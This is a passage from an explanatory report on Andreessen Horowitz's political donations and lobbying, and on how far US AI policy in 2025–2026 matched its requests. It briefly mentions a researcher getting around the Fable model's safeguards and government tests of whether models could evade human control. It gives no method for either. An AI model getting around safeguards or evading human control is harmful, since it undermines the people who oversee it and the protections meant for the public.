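The firm has also kept its ties with Democrats in Washington. In 2025 it hired Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser under Biden, to advise on AI, cybersecurity and its investments in defence and industry. Its policy staff come from both parties, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. In spring 2025, Andreessen and Chris Dixon, another a16z partner, accepted an invitation from moderate Democrats to a policy conference on AI and crypto.

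The donations are less balanced. Follow the Crypto, a tracker that uses federal election data, lists $188,600 from a16z and its people to the Democrats' Senate campaign committee and $479,534 to the Republican equivalent. It also lists gifts to senior House Democrats such as Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar. All of these are far smaller than the $12 million for MAGA Inc., so the gifts to Democrats look more like insurance against a change of government than equal support for both parties.

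Donations don't guarantee agreement either. Horowitz and Dixon gave to Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, in May 2025. A year later Andreessen said on a podcast that AI workers never file "HR complaints", and Khanna responded by calling for higher taxes on AI agents than on human workers, as Common Dreams reported.

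## Did policy follow what a16z asked for?

Policy mostly followed what a16z asked for in 2025, but only partly in 2026. In Trump's first year back, his administration repealed Biden's AI order, opposed state AI laws and published a plan that a16z's lobbyists praised. In 2026 officials grew alarmed about models that could help hackers, and the government began to restrict some of those models. The firm's own influence is clearest in the campaign against state laws, although much bigger companies wanted the same thing.

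### What the firm asked for

a16z wants the government to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Someone who commits fraud with an AI system should face the usual penalties for fraud, but the company that trained the model shouldn't need permission to release it. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, also ask the government to keep open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, free of restrictions, and to give Congress and the states separate roles. Matt Perault is the firm's head of AI policy.

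a16z set out its requests most fully in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in mid-December 2025. Several of its nine proposals are about public spending on training, research and computing, but others would create obligations. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services, and parents of teenagers would get controls over privacy and time limits. Developers of the more powerful models would have to disclose basic facts, such as who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers and what it is for. A federal office would test whether models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or evade human control. Congress would regulate model development, while states could still punish harmful uses within their borders.

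The roadmap wouldn't require developers to test a model before release, report accidents or hire an auditor. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposes a16z on state laws, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm's plan does little about the dangers of AI and would require only the most basic information from developers. He is right about the disclosures, since buyers would expect to find most of them on a product's web page. The proposal for a federal testing office is more substantial, though a16z doesn't propose giving the office power to stop a release.

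It's also unclear how small a company must be to count as "Little Tech". Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was writing an AI safety bill, asked the firm's policy team how to define a small developer. He told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z suggested including any company with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products, which he said would cover practically every company on Earth. The firm was targeting Bores politically by then, so he is not a neutral source.

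Groups that a16z supports sometimes contradict each other too. An affiliate of Leading the Future backed an AI safety bill in Illinois, while the American Innovators Network, which a16z belongs to, criticized it. The Revolving Door Project cites a reporter's suspicion that a16z was hedging its bets.

### What it got in 2025

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office. His administration also dropped the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Andreessen had urged the repeal, but it is poor evidence of his firm's influence because others in the industry had urged it too and Trump had already promised it in his platform.

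State laws were harder to override, because a president can't do it alone. Earlier in 2025 the House had passed a version of Trump's tax bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that a16z and OpenAI supported the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that Andreessen shared posts in favour of it. The Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties.

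The firm later tried to distance itself slightly from the moratorium. McCune and Perault still defend the attempt in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a podcast apparently recorded in spring 2026. But Perault adds that the firm would accept state laws aimed specifically at AI fraud, while the moratorium would have allowed only general laws that also covered AI.

Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, encouraged open models and directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. Both passages suited a16z, though a threat to withhold money is much weaker than a ban on state laws. McCune later praised the plan as an important first step. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, judged that the whole industry had come out ahead, so the plan is weak evidence about a16z in particular.

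In November the White House tried again in Congress. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a drive to block some state AI laws through the defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it is a convenient place for measures that might fail alone. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune was the first person outside government to be called about the idea. He supported it immediately and helped coordinate Sacks, Scalise and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

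The attempt failed anyway. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure (Insurance Journal, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). a16z had now failed twice in one year to get a policy it badly wanted through a Republican Congress, despite its supposed veto over AI proposals.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The order required the attorney general to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to sue states, according to The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout*. It also required White House officials to draft recommendations for a federal law, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. A source close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z helped the administration draft the order.

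The order also echoes a legal argument a16z had promoted, based on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state can't burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. In one version of the test, judges ask whether a law's burdens on the rest of the country clearly exceed its benefits at home. a16z wants judges to have more data on both. Perault concedes that this data might help some state laws survive.

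That month, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a less noticed change that also suited the firm. It would no longer require developers of health software to disclose how they built and tested their AI tools, or what risks the tools might pose to patients. The Revolving Door Project notes that a16z had lobbied the department. Bowman-Davis, the former a16z fellow, was apparently still working there, but the Project doesn't connect him with the rule.

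The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026 and asked for a law by the end of the year. They covered child safety, copyright, liability and the preemption of state laws, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). McCune and Perault were pleased that the recommendations included few rules on model development and left states their ordinary police powers. A month earlier, two congressional aides had told Birnbaum and Seddiq that leading Republicans were using a16z's roadmap as the starting point for a bill. If Congress passes a similar law, it would matter far more than the December order because it would bind the states and outlast Trump's term.

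### What changed in 2026

The administration became more cautious after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic limited access to about 50 companies. When it wanted to raise the number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

In May Krishnan helped broker the agreement that gave the government early access to new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. This counts against the view that he was in the White House to do a16z's bidding, though the agreement is closer to the firm's wishes than it first appears. In its own roadmap, a16z calls for government testing of dangerous capabilities. On their podcast, McCune and Perault warn that even a voluntary testing scheme could work like a licence, for example if it rewarded companies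 for passing, perhaps with protection from lawsuits, and large companies found it easier to pass. Nobody has reported a reward like that in the May agreement.

Trump almost adopted a more formal scheme. On 21 May he was due to sign an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. He postponed it while executives were travelling to the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the postponement to calls Trump received from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting could turn into licensing, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

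Sacks's argument is very close to the one McCune and Perault had made, but Kahn doesn't mention a16z. Andreessen often spoke to Trump by phone, so the firm may have lobbied privately, but there is no evidence that it did. Its investments don't settle the question, because it has stakes in both OpenAI, which favoured the order, and xAI, which is run by Musk, who opposed it.

On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, still voluntary, with a 30-day review period, according to the law firm Haug Partners. Experts disagreed about how much it mattered. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS saw little appetite for regulation and concluded that the people who want AI to advance as fast as possible were still in charge. By contrast, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the order as the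 administration's biggest step towards federal oversight of AI. Both views can be right, because the administration had started with almost no oversight.

The Commerce Department then took a much harsher step on 12 June, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic responded by removing the models for everyone, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it, according to Tech Policy Press. About two weeks later, Commerce eased the block on Mythos.

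This is the clearest case of the government doing what a16z opposes. Officials restricted a model because of what it might be able to do, without waiting for someone to misuse it, and any startup that relied on Fable lost access overnight. Even Sacks, the firm's best-known ally, defended this compulsory restriction in June, after helping to stop a voluntary testing scheme in May. In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026), he argued that if Fable's guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them.

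Andreessen came closest to responding publicly in a long satirical post on X. According to Coinlive, he mocked both opponents and supporters of AI regulation and reached no single conclusion. The firm doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the May agreement, the June order or the September accord, though a statement would be easy to miss.

The accord, signed at the White House on 29 September, was a return to a lighter approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to one page of terms with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it isn't legally binding. It also asks each company to adopt safety procedures and set up an internal team to check its work. ABC News reported that, as of 10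 October, the administration had given no details of how this would prevent harm.

McCune had warned on the podcast about a similar system, in which the ten biggest labs devise their own tests, a regulator approves them and startups can't compete. The accord lets large companies design their own controls, but it doesn't bind anyone else. It would also have been strange for a16z to fight the accord, because the firm has ties to half of the signatories through its stakes in OpenAI and xAI and Andreessen's seat on Meta's board.

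### Did a16z cause the December order?

The December 2025 order is the best test of the firm's influence, because reporters have found more evidence that the firm was involved in it than in any other decision.

a16z certainly asked early. It had supported the moratorium months before, and in November Andreessen wrote on X that "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", according to the Revolving Door Project. The roadmap, however, apparently came out a few days after the order, so officials can't have copied the published version.

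But a16z was one of several companies that wanted federal rules to replace state ones. Insurance Journal also lists Meta, OpenAI and Google. Trump publicly urged Congress in November to block state AI laws. His campaign explains this less convincingly than it explains the repeal of Biden's order. The AI promise in his platform, as Andreessen read it out on the 2024 podcast, was about that order and free speech, and didn't mention the states. Somebody probably persuaded Trump after the election, most likely Sacks, since he led the push in Congress.

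There is very little evidence that a former a16z employee changed the outcome. The Revolving Door Project credits Krishnan with helping to draft the order, but Birnbaum and Seddiq don't. Even if he did help, he was working with Sacks, who already wanted the same policy.

Trump would probably have signed some order against state AI laws without a16z's help. The firm more likely influenced the order's legal reasoning than the decision to sign it. Even for that, the evidence is one unnamed source and the similarity between the order and the firm's argument.

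### Did the founders get what they were promised?

Masnick's Techdirt article makes the best case that policy didn't follow what a16z asked for. In 2024 a16z's founders said Biden would hold back powerful models and Trump wouldn't. By late June 2026, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models and made OpenAI limit the release of GPT 5.6. Masnick could find no sign that either founder regretted his choice, and took their silence as proof that access had mattered more to them than policy. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* makes a similar argument about the industry as a whole.

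Masnick also quotes Jason Calacanis, another technology investor. When asked why his peers had been so angry with Biden, Calacanis said, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." His answer is revealing about attitudes in Silicon Valley, but he isn't a partner at a16z and was describing other people's motives.

Dean Ball's criticism is harder to dismiss, because he drafted the Action Plan. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argues that the supposedly voluntary June order had created a licensing system in practice. He adds, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval, so every request would be refused. He may blame the order too much. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), Commerce used a 2018 export control law against Anthropic. It could have done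 so even if Trump had never signed the June order. But a startup with a powerful new model would face just as much uncertainty either way.

But a16z got most of what it wanted on state laws, except an act of Congress. The May testing order came back weaker, Commerce eased its controls on Mythos within weeks, and the September accord left six very large companies to supervise themselves. ABC News reported that panellists at an October investment event in San Francisco, part of a series organized by a16z, praised the government's support for the industry. Masnick's argument would have been harder to make in October than at the end of June, when he was writing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes June as a month of "unprecedented expansion" in federal oversight of the most advanced AI.

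The founders could also argue that they never promised that the government would leave every model alone. Horowitz said on the 2024 podcast, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," and a model that can break into critical computer systems is a reasonable candidate for regulation. But to make that argument, they would have to say publicly that the June controls were justified, and they don't appear to have done so.

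Masnick is on firmer ground about access. Andreessen's appointment to the Defense Policy Board came on the day the article appeared.
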